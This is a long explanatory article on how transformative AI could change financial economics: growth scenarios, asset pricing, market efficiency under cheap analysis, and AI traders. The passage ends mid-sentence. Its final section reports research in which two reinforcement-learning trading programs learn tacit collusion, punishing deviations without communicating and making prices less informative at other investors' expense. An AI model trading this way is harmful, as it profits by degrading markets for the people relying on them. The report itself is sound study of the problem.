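# What transformative AI would mean for financial economics: markets, firms and the price of risk

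## What is transformative AI, and which assumptions of finance does it touch?

Financial economics studies how markets set prices for shares, bonds and other claims on future money, how firms raise and spend money, and what investors earn for bearing risk. Its standard models assume that researching a company takes time and paid work, that people run firms, that economies grow at a fairly steady rate, and that investors expect to live to collect their returns. Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that has a large and lasting effect on economic growth, living standards or human survival. It might make all four assumptions false.

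### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A longer version of the definition gives several ways to qualify. For example, AI could do the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, or it could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that then drives the transition. Because the definition depends on AI's effects, a system that outperformed people in only a few important fields could qualify without being artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can.

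Economists have since looked for something they can measure. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, define the threshold as growth in total factor productivity (TFP) of at least three to five times its historical average. TFP is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. In the United States it has grown by about 1% a year since the Second World War, so the threshold there is about 3 to 5% a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, prefer a structural test, under which AI is transformative once capital can replace labour closely enough to drive growth on its own. Today a factory that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets much less than double the output. If AI met this test, the factory could keep growing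 by adding machines alone.

AI could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. Productivity could surge while firms still needed workers, who would then receive part of the gains as wages. Under Trammell and Korinek's condition, labour's share of income falls towards zero, so an investor's gains or losses depend heavily on what they own.

As of December 2026, AI systems already carry out long professional tasks as agents. These are programs that plan, write and run code, search the internet and revise their own output. In one asset pricing paper, *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) gave AI agents a page-and-a-half outline and a set of tests. The agents formalised the theory, proved propositions, downloaded data and produced a mostly complete paper in about five rounds. They used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. Their judgement was weak. Without detailed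 guidance, they could not turn a good referee report into a coherent revision, and they missed an error in Chen's outline that made one proposition false as written.

People use AI for much less work than it could help with. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate that by mid-2026 AI could help with about 14% of the work in the US economy, but people used it for only a tenth of that, or about 1.4% of all US work.

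### From a rounding error to an explosion

The best-known low estimate is from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In Fortune (2024), he estimated that AI would meaningfully affect 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within a decade and save about 14% on each. By Hulten's theorem, the gain to the whole economy equals the share of tasks affected times the average saving on them, which here is a little over 0.6%. Acemoglu's own figure is 0.66% more total factor productivity (TFP) after ten years, or 0.06% a year. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) then lowers the figure to less than 0.53%, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn and many of the remaining ones are hard.

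Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) in June that very large gains would need something close to AGI, and he doubted that it was near. A month later he publicly backed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The two positions are compatible because his supporting comment was about redirecting AI to benefit workers and contained no growth forecast.

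At the high end, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, projects growth of 10 to 20% a year, which Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026) compares with Acemoglu's figure.

Korinek and colleagues put such views into one model, which the Anthropic Institute published. In each of their three scenarios, AI takes over or assists a growing share of cognitive work up to 2030. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not offer them as predictions.

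| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Labour income above the no-AI path | – | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Capital income above the no-AI path | – | 3.1% | 18.9% | 81.4% |
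| Net return to capital | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Acemoglu's style of arithmetic comes close to reproducing the model's productivity gains. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of tasks and more than doubles productivity on them (a log gain of 0.80), and labour starts with 60% of income. Multiplying 0.30, 0.80 and 0.60 gives about 14%, against 13.4% in the model. In the modest scenario, both methods give 0.7%. The modest and extreme camps can therefore agree on the method and still differ twentyfold, because they disagree about how much work AI will do and how well.

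The model leaves out catastrophic risk and disruption in financial markets. It also does not link the return on capital to the economy's growth rate. Korinek and colleagues expect that such a link could raise the return substantially, so the 8.3% in the last column may well be too low.

They also surveyed 10,980 US adults and fed the model the answers of the 3,259 who completed every question. The median answer implied GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario, but a quarter of the answers implied 3% or less and another quarter implied 19% or more. The range estimated from investment data is no narrower. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra cumulative growth by 2030.

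Explosive growth is a different kind of claim, that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek show the mechanism with the simplest possible economy, in which machines can do everything workers do:

output = A × machines + B × workers

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose each machine adds 0.3 of a machine a year after wear and consumption. The stock of machines then grows by 30% a year, output soon grows at nearly the same rate, and workers' contribution becomes a tiny share of the total. If engineers also keep raising A, the growth rate rises to 40%, then 60%, without leveling off.

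The usual objection to explosive growth is that natural resources are limited. When Trammell and Korinek add land, a fixed factor that earns 5% of income, growth becomes steady again, at a rate equal to technical progress divided by land's share. If technical progress is 1% a year, the economy grows 20% a year. In today's economy, where capital earns about a third of income and labour is the factor that machines cannot multiply, the same progress yields growth of 1.5%. Such a resource limit rules out an explosion in the strict sense but still leaves growth more than ten times faster than now.

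It is less settled whether automated research alone could set off explosive growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that the answer depends on whether the feedback from growth to research outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Better technology speeds up research in other fields, and higher output funds more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of work elsewhere produces a singularity, or runaway growth, within six years. In the 2030 scenarios, by contrast, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity. Anton Korinek is an author of both papers. The scenario model omits some of the feedback between research and automation that drives the six-year result, and the paper calls its estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

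### The three bodies of theory

Investors have to make decisions before this debate is settled. Someone who buys a thirty-year bond today is exposed to all of these possible futures, and financial economics has three sets of tools for analyzing such investments.

A market is efficient to the degree that prices already reflect what people can know, so that an investor gains nothing by trading on yesterday's news. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) cites the papers that shaped this idea: Paul Samuelson's 1965 proof that properly anticipated prices fluctuate randomly, Eugene Fama's 1970 review of the evidence, and Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 argument that a perfectly efficient market is impossible, because nobody would pay for research if prices already reflected its findings.

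Corporate finance studies which projects a firm should pay for, whether it should raise the money by borrowing or by selling shares, and how owners can keep control of the people who run the business. Much of it concerns agency cost, the loss when someone who acts for an owner has different aims or knows things the owner doesn't. The standard example is a manager who buys a rival mainly to run a bigger company.

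Asset pricing explains why investors pay more for one stream of future payments than for another. Most of the rest of finance depends on one of its formulas.

Research on AI has reached all three. *(Generative) AI in Financial Economics* (Mo and Ouyang, 2025) reviews this research in 126 pages, under six headings that range from AI as an analytic tool to household finance and the risks AI brings to markets. None of the headings is devoted to an economy growing at 15% a year or to human survival.

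### How an asset gets its price

The pricing equation says:

price = expected (discount factor × payoff)

The stochastic discount factor is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state, before weighting by that state's probability. It is high in states where people expect to be poor, because an extra unit helps them most there, and low in states where they expect to be rich.

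Take two possible states next year, a boom and a slump, each with a probability of one half. Let the discount factor be 0.8 in the boom and 1.1 in the slump. Three assets pay 100 on average:

| | Pays in boom | Pays in slump | Price today | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 150 | 50 | 87.5 | 14.3% |
| Safe bond | 100 | 100 | 95 | 5.3% |
| Insurance | 50 | 150 | 102.5 | −2.4% |

The share's price is ½ × 0.8 × 150 + ½ × 1.1 × 50 = 87.5, and the other prices are calculated the same way. Investors pay least for the share because it pays well when they need money least. They accept an expected loss on the insurance because it pays in the slump. The nine-point gap between the share and the bond is the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over risk-free assets. The same formula gives an interest rate when applied to the safe bond, which is how AI growth forecasts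 matter for bond markets.

The discount factors themselves come from consumption. In the most common version,

discount factor = β × (consumption next year ÷ consumption today)^(−γ)

where β measures patience and γ is risk aversion, how strongly an investor dislikes uncertain consumption. The open question is whose consumption to put in.

It hardly matters when markets are complete, meaning that people can buy a claim on each state separately, either directly or by combining other assets. The bond and the share above are enough for two states. Someone who buys one and a half bonds and sells one share short (borrows it, sells it and owes its payoff) gets nothing in the boom and 100 in the slump. This costs 1.5 × 95 − 87.5 = 55, the same price the formula gives for such a claim. When everyone can make trades like this, people who fear the slump buy protection from people who fear it less, until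 all of them value a unit of slump consumption equally. An economist can then treat the population as one average consumer.

If there is a third state, such as a sudden leap in AI, two assets no longer suffice. Markets are incomplete when people cannot insure or trade some risk with any available asset. Chen models such a case, in which a leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Chen sets β at 0.96 and γ at 4. Leaving ordinary growth aside, the discount factor is 0.96 × 1.5^(−4), about 0.19, when calculated from total consumption, and 0.96 × 0.75^(−4), about 3.03, when calculated from the household's own consumption.

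The second number is sixteen times the first. Judged by the total, money after the leap is worth little, but the household would pay a high price for it. The household cannot buy enough of it, because much of what would pay off is founders' stakes, shares in unlisted companies and claims on firms that don't exist yet. Chen chose these values to illustrate the model, and the gap is sensitive to them. With a risk aversion of 2, it shrinks to a factor of four.

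### The assumptions at stake

Six assumptions hold these theories together, and transformative AI puts pressure on each of them.

- Analysis is costly. Investors who do research earn a reward for it, and the reward keeps prices informative. AI that could read every company's accounts for almost nothing would cut the cost, and possibly the reward with it.

- Traders differ. A sale needs a buyer with another opinion, another need or another piece of news. If most investors consult the same few AI models, they may all want to sell on the same morning.

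- Managers are human. Share options, boards and audits exist to deal with people who tire, get greedy and want to keep their jobs. An AI system that ran a division might have none of these failings and others that no board has met. The edges of the firm could move too: Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, describe work on a "Coasean singularity", in which AI agents make dealing with outsiders so cheap that the reasons for having firms weaken.

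- The past is a guide to risk. Analysts estimate risk from decades of data in which growth and labour's share of income barely moved. US growth in the dot-com boom peaked at 4.7%, in 1999, and the extreme scenario has more than three times that. Recent data help little, since the three scenarios start from the same readings in mid-2026 and hardly separate before the end of 2027.

- One average consumer can stand for all. In the extreme scenario GDP is almost a third higher and total labour income is 0.5% higher, so nearly the whole gain goes to owners of capital. Within labour, the wage bill of cognitive occupations falls 31% below its no-AI path while that of other workers rises by nearly as much. An average across these groups describes none of them.

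- Investors survive to collect. Put a 1% chance of human extinction into the two-state example, leave everything else alone, and the safe bond drops from 95 to 94.05, because in one case out of a hundred nobody is there to be paid. The agents that drafted Chen's paper set consumption after extinction at zero. Chen points out that "undefined" would be cleaner, and the formula shows why: at zero consumption the discount factor is infinite while the asset pays nothing, and infinity times zero is not a price.

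## Would markets become efficient if analysis were almost free?

Prices have to stay somewhat imperfect, or nobody would pay for research. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) gives a formula for how imperfect they must be. The result depends on the cost of research, so the formula provides a first estimate of the effect of cheap AI analysis.

### What research has to earn

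In the model, traders choose between a safe asset and a share. A trader can pay a cost c to learn one part of the share's payoff, called the signal, in advance, but nobody can foresee the rest.

Traders who pay for the signal buy when it is good, which pushes up the price. The others know this and take a high price as a hint of good news. The hint is unreliable because the supply of shares also varies at random. A low price may mean that informed traders have bad news, or only that some households sold shares to pay for a new roof. Buying and selling for reasons unrelated to an asset's value is noise trading. As more traders pay for the signal, their orders drown out the noise, the hint improves, and paying becomes less worthwhile. Traders stop switching sides when the two groups do equally well:

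e^(2γc) = Var(payoff | price) / Var(payoff | signal)

The numerator is the variance that remains for someone who sees only the price, and the denominator is the variance that remains for someone who bought the signal. Risk aversion, γ, here measures dislike of gambles for a fixed sum of money, so its values can't be compared with those in the discount factor formula above.

Suppose γ is 2 and research costs 0.05. Then the ratio is e^0.2, or 1.22, so traders who skip the research face 22% more variance than those who do it. That gap makes the research worth paying for. If AI cuts the cost to 0.005, the ratio falls to 1.02 and the gap to 2%.

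To see what this does to the price, let the signal and the unforeseeable part each have a variance of 1, and let the supply of shares vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model then gives:

| Cost of research | Variance ratio | Traders who pay | Share of the signal's variation that the price reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.22 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.005 | 1.02 | 70% | 98% |
| 0.0025 | 1.01 | 100% | 99% |
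| 0 | 1.01 | 100% | 99% |

When research costs about 0.0025, everyone pays for it. Below that cost, the formula no longer applies, and cheaper research doesn't make the price any more informative. Random supply still keeps the price from revealing 1% of the signal's variation.

As long as some traders remain uninformed, more noise trading doesn't make the price less informative, because it leads more traders to pay for research. If the noise doubles when research costs 0.05, the share of traders who pay also doubles, to 38%, and the price still reflects 78% of the signal. Once everyone pays, no more traders can become informed to offset the noise, and doubling it raises the share of the signal that the price doesn't reflect from 1% to 4%. So when analysis is almost free, noise trading sets the limit on how informative prices can be.

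Without noise, the model has no equilibrium when the signal costs less than about 0.17. If some traders paid for the signal, the price would reveal it completely, and each of them would do better to save the money and infer the signal from the price. If nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and a trader would gain by buying the signal. Grossman and Stiglitz also show that trade between informed and uninformed investors disappears when research is cheap enough, because people with the same information want to hold the same assets. Nearly free analysis would therefore bring accurate prices and very little speculation.

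### New facts and better readings

The model has only one kind of information, but AI makes some research much cheaper and leaves other research about as costly as before. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Hajime Shimao contrasts two investors. One visits a supplier and learns that orders are unexpectedly strong. The other runs an AI model over published reports and finds a pattern that others missed. Both can profit and both move the price, but only the first has found a fact that was not already public.

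*The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026) lists what language models cannot easily reach: firms' proprietary data, inside information, the judgement of experienced investors, deals that come through personal contacts, and private loans with unusual terms. Some of these barriers will last longer than others, because law and contract will still protect confidential data as models improve, whereas AI may acquire the skill to judge investments and understand complicated loans.

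Simonian also argues that cheap analysis can make markets less efficient, because it produces more false discoveries. If a fund tests 10,000 worthless trading rules at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 will pass. Grossman and Stiglitz's traders never trade on false discoveries, because the signal they buy is always genuine. In their model, anyone who did would be a noise trader. Cheap analysis could therefore add noise when there are no more researchers to offset it.

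Prices seem to reflect public information better than private information. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites Page and Siemroth's study of 664 experimental markets, in which prices incorporated almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. Outside the laboratory, though, public information is harder to interpret. Blockworks' *The new math of new news* describes research that found markets surprisingly slow to absorb news reports. AI could therefore still improve prices a good deal by reading what is already public.

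### How better forecasts can hide private news

Better reading of public data improves an investor's forecast, but it also reduces how much the investor's private information changes that forecast. Suppose an investor is forecasting a quantity with a variance of 1 and has a private clue about it, with a typical error of 0.7. With no useful public data, the best forecast gives the clue a weight of 0.67. With two public observations, each with a typical error of 1.5, the weight falls to 0.52, and with twelve it falls to 0.24. An AI that extracts more from the public record has the same effect as extra observations.

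How strongly investors trade on a clue also depends on risk:

response to the clue = weight on the clue ÷ (risk aversion × remaining variance)

A better forecast also reduces the remaining variance, which encourages larger trades and works against the effect of the lower weight on the clue. Shimao proves that the lower weight has the larger effect when the new AI first enters the market, if the clue concerns the same thing that drives the payoff. In the main example, just over half of investors get an AI that can use three earlier rounds of prices, payouts and economic releases as well as the latest release. Their weight on the clue falls from 0.197 to 0.125, and the remaining variance falls from 0.411 to 0.328. With a risk aversion of 0.9, the response of their trades to the clue drops from 0.53 to 0.42.

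Less private news then reaches the price. Shimao measures this by the precision of new information, meaning how clearly an observer could separate investors' private news from noise trading. This precision falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when the AI arrives, and to 2.07 once all investors have retrained their models on the new prices. In one example, much of the second drop comes from investors who never upgraded. They refit their old models to prices that others' AI has changed, and then trade less on their own clues.

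The same prices become more useful to people with weak tools, who can learn from them the results of analysis they could not do themselves. Shimao first calculated these effects exactly, for a market in which every forecast is the best that its data allow. A separate simulation used small neural networks, one with 200 adjustable parameters and one with 4,260. All the figures below come from these artificial markets.

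| | Before stronger AI spreads | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact calculation** | | |
| Precision of new information | 2.47 | 2.07 |
| Uncertainty left for a limited observer | 0.207 | 0.160 |
| Uncertainty left for an advanced observer | 0.122 | 0.128 |
| Benefit of upgrading | 0.0233 | 0.0102 |
| **Neural-network simulation** | | |
| Error that the price removes for a limited observer | 0.0480 | 0.0539 |
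| Error that the price removes for an advanced observer | 0.0321 | 0.0299 |
| Benefit of upgrading | 0.0213 | 0.0119 |

In the simulation, the price becomes 12.4% more helpful to the limited observer and 6.8% less helpful to the advanced one. The benefit of upgrading falls by 44%, before counting the cost of computing. By Grossman and Stiglitz's logic, a buyer gains less from an AI system once the price reflects the conclusions of rivals using the same system. This would weaken an arms race in trading AI, though the benefit of upgrading never reaches zero in these examples.

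The losses are modest. In the exact calculation, the advanced observer's uncertainty rises by only 5%, while the limited observer's falls by 22%. The neural networks are also tiny by current standards, and their trading rules kept changing when Shimao continued to retrain them on fresh data. Their results come from a market after six rounds of learning and may not show where it would settle.

Investors in this model, however, get their clues for free. In reality, someone must pay for the trip to the supplier, and a clue that adds less to the forecast is less worth paying for. Research on earlier technology is mixed. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites Weller's 2018 finding that algorithmic trading can reduce information gathering, so prices reflect less about companies' fundamentals, but also cites work by Dugast and Foucault in which abundant data make prices more informative.

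### Two tests outside the simulations

Shimao looked for related patterns in 58,807 quarterly observations of US firms from 2018 to 2025. A simple statistical model with 14 inputs and a richer one with 54 each forecast how far a firm's next earnings would differ from analysts' expectations. Adding the firm's current share price, market value and latest monthly return to both models cut the simple model's squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%. The simple model improved more in seven of the eight years.

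This supports one step in the argument, that a price is less useful to someone who has already done the analysis. But both gains are very small, and in the main version of the test the richer model's gain could be due to chance. The data also do not record which investors used AI or what they knew privately, so they cannot show whether the spread of AI makes prices reflect fewer new facts.

In the same data, when firms announced their results, share prices rose over two days by about 0.43% for each unit of earnings surprise that the richer model had failed to predict, and by about 0.12% for each unit that its additional analysis had predicted. Investors may already have priced in the predictable part, or it may matter less to a firm's long-run value. Shimao's tests do not distinguish between these explanations.

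The other test used language models. GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol read anonymous accounts for 50 company-quarters, along with an invented research note about the next earnings surprise. Shimao changed the note's estimate from −0.8 to +0.8 and measured how far each model's forecast moved per unit of change:

| Public data supplied | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts only | 0.705 | 0.684 |
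| Accounts and past share returns | 0.749 | 0.707 |

With the full data, the newer model gave the note about 6% less weight than the older one did, and the gap between them was nearly twice as large as with accounts alone. This fits the idea that better analysis crowds out private clues, but other results fit it badly. Both models relied more on the note when they had more public data, whereas the theory predicts that useful data should make them rely on it less. In an earlier set of 20 cases, most of the gap remained when Shimao swapped in another company's returns. In a separate check, past returns did not improve earnings forecasts for the 50 cases. There is therefore little reason to think the newer model gave the note less weight because it learned more from the returns.

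### When the learning method is the limit

In Shimao's exact calculation, investors make the best possible use of the data their AI can handle. Ellis, Piccione and Zhang (2026), in *Equilibrium Information Aggregation Under Machine Learning*, instead study traders whose learning method leaves things out. They start from Martin Hellwig's 1980 model, in which each trader receives a private signal about an asset's value and sees its price. If traders combine the signal and the price perfectly, the price comes to reflect everyone's signals as noise trading disappears.

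Ellis and colleagues replace perfect reasoning with the Chow–Liu tree, a standard machine-learning procedure from 1968. It simplifies the relationships among variables by keeping the strongest links between pairs, as long as the links do not form a loop. With three variables (the value, the price and the trader's signal), it keeps two links and drops the weakest.

If the price reflected nearly all the signals, it would be more closely related to each trader's signal than the asset's value is. The procedure would then drop the link between signal and value, and traders would forecast from the price alone. But if nobody traded on their signals, the price could not reflect them. The price therefore has to stay imperfect enough for some traders to keep using their own information under the procedure.

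The shortfall can be large. With five groups of traders whose signals have errors as variable as the value itself, pooling all the signals would explain 83% of the variation in value. As noise disappears, the share explained by the price approaches 83% if traders reason perfectly, but only 69% with the tree. At the very low noise level that Ellis and colleagues use as their baseline, only about four traders in a thousand still use their own signals.

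In a problem this small, a trader could recover the missing link with an ordinary regression and would profit from it. The result matters for real markets only if they contain so many variables that every practical method must omit some relationships. Ellis and colleagues consider this possible because markets generate trillions of prices, even though neural networks may have trillions of parameters. The gap also narrows as the number of trader groups grows.

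Traders might make the opposite simplification, ignoring prices and forecasting only from their own data. In *Trading with High-Dimensional Data*, they do this because working out what others know from prices is too complex, and it is nearly as good as full rationality. In the model, this is a reason trading volume jumps on earnings dates. Traders who ignore prices still act on what they know, so their private information keeps reaching the market.

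### Who would still trade?

A well-informed buyer still needs a seller. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, consider a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the season. They prove that, under certain conditions, the trader cannot profit from the report because nobody will take the other side. This result, the no-trade theorem, assumes that traders dislike risk, that earlier trading has already shared risks as well as possible, and that everyone agrees on what any piece of evidence would mean. It also assumes common knowledge, meaning that all traders know that the others find the trade worthwhile, know that the others know this, and so on.

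In their example, made concrete here with a harvest, two traders consider a one-dollar bet. The first wins if the harvest is good, and the second wins if it is bad. There are five possible growing conditions, and each trader can only narrow them down.

| Condition | Probability of this condition and a good harvest | Probability of this condition and a bad harvest | First trader knows it is | Second trader knows it is |
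|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true condition is 3. The first trader knows it is 3 or 4 and calculates a two-in-three chance of a good harvest. The second knows it is 2 or 3 and calculates a two-in-three chance of a bad harvest, so both want to bet.

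Now suppose each trader considers how the other would reason. In condition 5, the first trader would know that the harvest was probably bad and would refuse the bet. So if the second trader knew it was 4 or 5 and saw the first accept, the second would infer condition 4, where the harvest is probably good, and should refuse too. The first trader can work out that the second would refuse in condition 4. That leaves only condition 3, where the odds are even, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly would turn down such a bet.

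Few people consider what the seller might know before they buy a share. If AI traders did, they would be more suspicious of every offer, and there would be less trade based purely on information. Current systems may not yet do this well, since *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* finds that AI agents struggle to reason about one another as the environment becomes more complex.

Milgrom and Stokey also show that prices can change to reflect all private information even though nobody trades. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that this assumes away the hard part by supposing that every trader can already calculate the right price. The objection is a good one, because in Grossman and Stiglitz's model information gets into the price through informed traders' orders, and without those orders it would have to get there some other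 way.

In practice, people trade because the theorem's conditions fail. Savers retire and firms hedge their costs, so they have reasons to trade that do not depend on knowing more than the other side. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes noise traders as agents whose existence theorists hypothesize, but much of the trading that models attribute to them comes from these ordinary financial needs. When markets are incomplete, people may also bet on one thing as an imperfect substitute for insuring against another, as Milgrom and Stokey note. Traders may also disagree about what the evidence means. Two careful investors could see the same advance in AI and draw opposite conclusions about growth, because neither has a past case to check against. Faster analysis would not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

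Breugem (2026) argues in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* that prices can stay imperfect without any noise traders. Most models assume that an investor's appetite for a gamble of fixed size does not depend on wealth. Under this assumption, the price combines investors' private opinions in a way that reveals their total evidence. With other preferences, it may not. For example, with logarithmic utility, a common alternative, and equal wealth, the price of a claim that pays 1 if an event happens is the average of investors' probabilities. Three investors with independent evidence might put the probability at 90%, 50% and 40%, or all three might put it at 60%. The price is 0.60 either way. If the investors started from even odds, their pooled evidence implies a probability of 86% in the first case and 77% in the second, but nobody can tell from the price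 which case it is.

This example assumes that investors do not learn from the price. Breugem reports numerical results in which investors do learn from it, yet prices remain imperfect and trade continues. These results are hard to reconcile with the no-trade theorem, which covers all risk-averse investors. Breugem's investors start with safe wealth and the same beliefs, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Risk-averse investors would trade only if they expected to gain, and they cannot all be right to expect that.

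AI advisers could also reduce noise by talking households out of pointless trades, which would leave researchers fewer people to profit from. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, as long as some traders remain uninformed, halving the noise halves the share of traders who pay for research and leaves the price just as informative. As noise approaches zero, trade disappears. Since real markets cost money to run, Grossman and Stiglitz expect them to close for lack of business before the paradox arises.

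### Firms and lenders that learn from prices

Traders who have done their own research rely less on the price for information, but people outside the market, such as company managers, also learn from it. Suppose a carmaker announces a new battery plant and its share price falls. Some of the sellers may know that a large customer is about to switch to a rival, which would give the managers good reason to reconsider the plant. If the price fell only because AI traders had reanalyzed the company's published accounts, the managers could have learned as much by running similar software themselves.

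Prices can therefore become more useful for one decision and less useful for another, as Shimao points out. A small bank without advanced AI could lend more wisely by watching share prices that reflect other people's analysis. A large manufacturer with its own AI would find fewer new facts in them. As AI gets cheaper, more firms and banks will be in the manufacturer's position, but they would not necessarily know less than they do now. In Shimao's exact calculation, where just over half of investors get the stronger AI, the uncertainty of an observer who upgrades at the same time falls from 0.207 to 0.128. Observers lose if they already had advanced tools and relied on prices for what they could not find out themselves.

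Such losses can spread beyond finance. Dou (2025), whose research shows that trading algorithms can come to collude, notes that less informative prices distort decisions in the real economy and so lower the value of the underlying businesses. Shimao's model does not estimate this damage, because the asset's payoffs in the model do not depend on its price.

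## How do markets behave when the traders are AI systems?

Prices depend on how much information AI systems have and how aggressively they trade on it, because informed buying reveals some of what the buyer knows.

### Hiding among the noise

Albert Kyle's 1985 model is the standard account of how aggressively an informed trader should trade. One trader knows what a share is worth, and noise traders buy and sell at random. A dealer, called the market maker, sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at the best estimate of the share's value given that total. Heavy buying could reflect good news or chance, so the dealer raises the price less than if the buying were known to be informed.

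Suppose the share is worth $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $10, and noise traders' net orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The dealer then raises the price by half a cent for each share of net buying. A trader who knows that the share is worth $110 expects to make:

profit = shares bought × (110 − 100 − 0.005 × shares bought)

The trader does best by buying 1,000 shares, which raises the price to $105 on average and earns $5,000. Buying 2,000 would push the price to $110 and leave no profit. Because the trader holds back, the price reflects only half of the variation in the share's value.

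Now suppose two traders know the value, and the dealer keeps the half-cent rule:

| | Shares bought | Average price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 667 each | $106.67 | $2,222 each |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 500 each | $105.00 | $2,500 each |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 500 and 750 | $106.25 | $1,875 and $2,813 |

Two traders do better if both hold back, but each is then tempted to cheat. The usual view is that people need to talk to each other to keep such an arrangement going.

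### Two programs that learn not to compete

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether AI traders could sustain collusion without communicating. They added a group of investors who look only at the price, buying when it is below the share's long-run average and selling when it is above. When this group is large, the dealer can easily pass shares on to it, and the price moves by a nearly fixed amount per share, as in the table above.

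The informed traders were two programs using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Each program kept a table of estimated long-run profits for every combination of situation and order size. A situation consisted of the last price, the share's last value and its current value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values and 15 order sizes, the table had 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updated one of them:

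new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The programs placed random orders at first, then increasingly chose whichever order had the highest estimate. They had no information about their rival or about how the market produced their profits. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped each session only when neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods. Sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to reach that point.

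With little noise trading and many price-only investors, the programs captured about 75% of the extra profit a perfect cartel could have made, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Each program earned about 54 on average in the model's units, compared with 49 under competition and 55 under a cartel, both calculated from the model's formulas.

The loss of information is larger. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by how much informed orders vary relative to noise orders. At this level of profit, the formulas imply that informed orders are 12.5% smaller than under competition, which lowers the measure by about 23%.

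### Punishment and discarded trades

The trading programs stopped competing in one of two ways, depending on the market. In markets with little noise and many investors who traded only on price, the programs learned to punish each other.

While the programs were still choosing orders at random, large orders looked profitable. Once both programs chose them regularly, profits fell, and so did the programs' estimates of what large orders would earn. Eventually, small orders had the higher estimate after a moderate price move. When both programs then placed small orders, the next price move was also moderate, so they kept placing small orders. After a big price move, large orders still had the higher estimate, so both programs placed them and earned less. A program that cheated by placing a large order after a moderate move therefore reduced its own later profits as well as its rival's, although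 neither had any concept of cheating.

Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the programs. When the order was 0.25% of a program's usual order, the programs didn't respond. When it was between 2.5% and 15%, both programs traded more aggressively for about two periods, and the increase was similar across that range. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared. This is strong evidence that the programs used prices to monitor each other. This kind of collusion therefore depends on informative prices, even though it makes prices less informative.

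When noise trading is heavy, or price-only investors are few, prices reveal too little for punishment to work. The programs still held back from large orders, because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose a program tries a large purchase just as noise traders happen to buy too. The price overshoots, the program takes a big loss, and its estimate of the order's profit falls so far that it rarely tries the order again. If noise traders sell instead, the program makes a windfall and repeats the order until later results correct the estimate. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates. Large orders are the most exposed to noise, so both programs discard them, even though they would be profitable.

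To tell the two mechanisms apart, Dou and colleagues forced one program to place a larger order for a single period. With little noise, both programs traded aggressively in the next period and lost money. With heavy noise, the other program did not react, even though the larger order had cost it money.

The programs earned about the same in both kinds of market, but other people paid for it. These results are for markets with many price-only investors:

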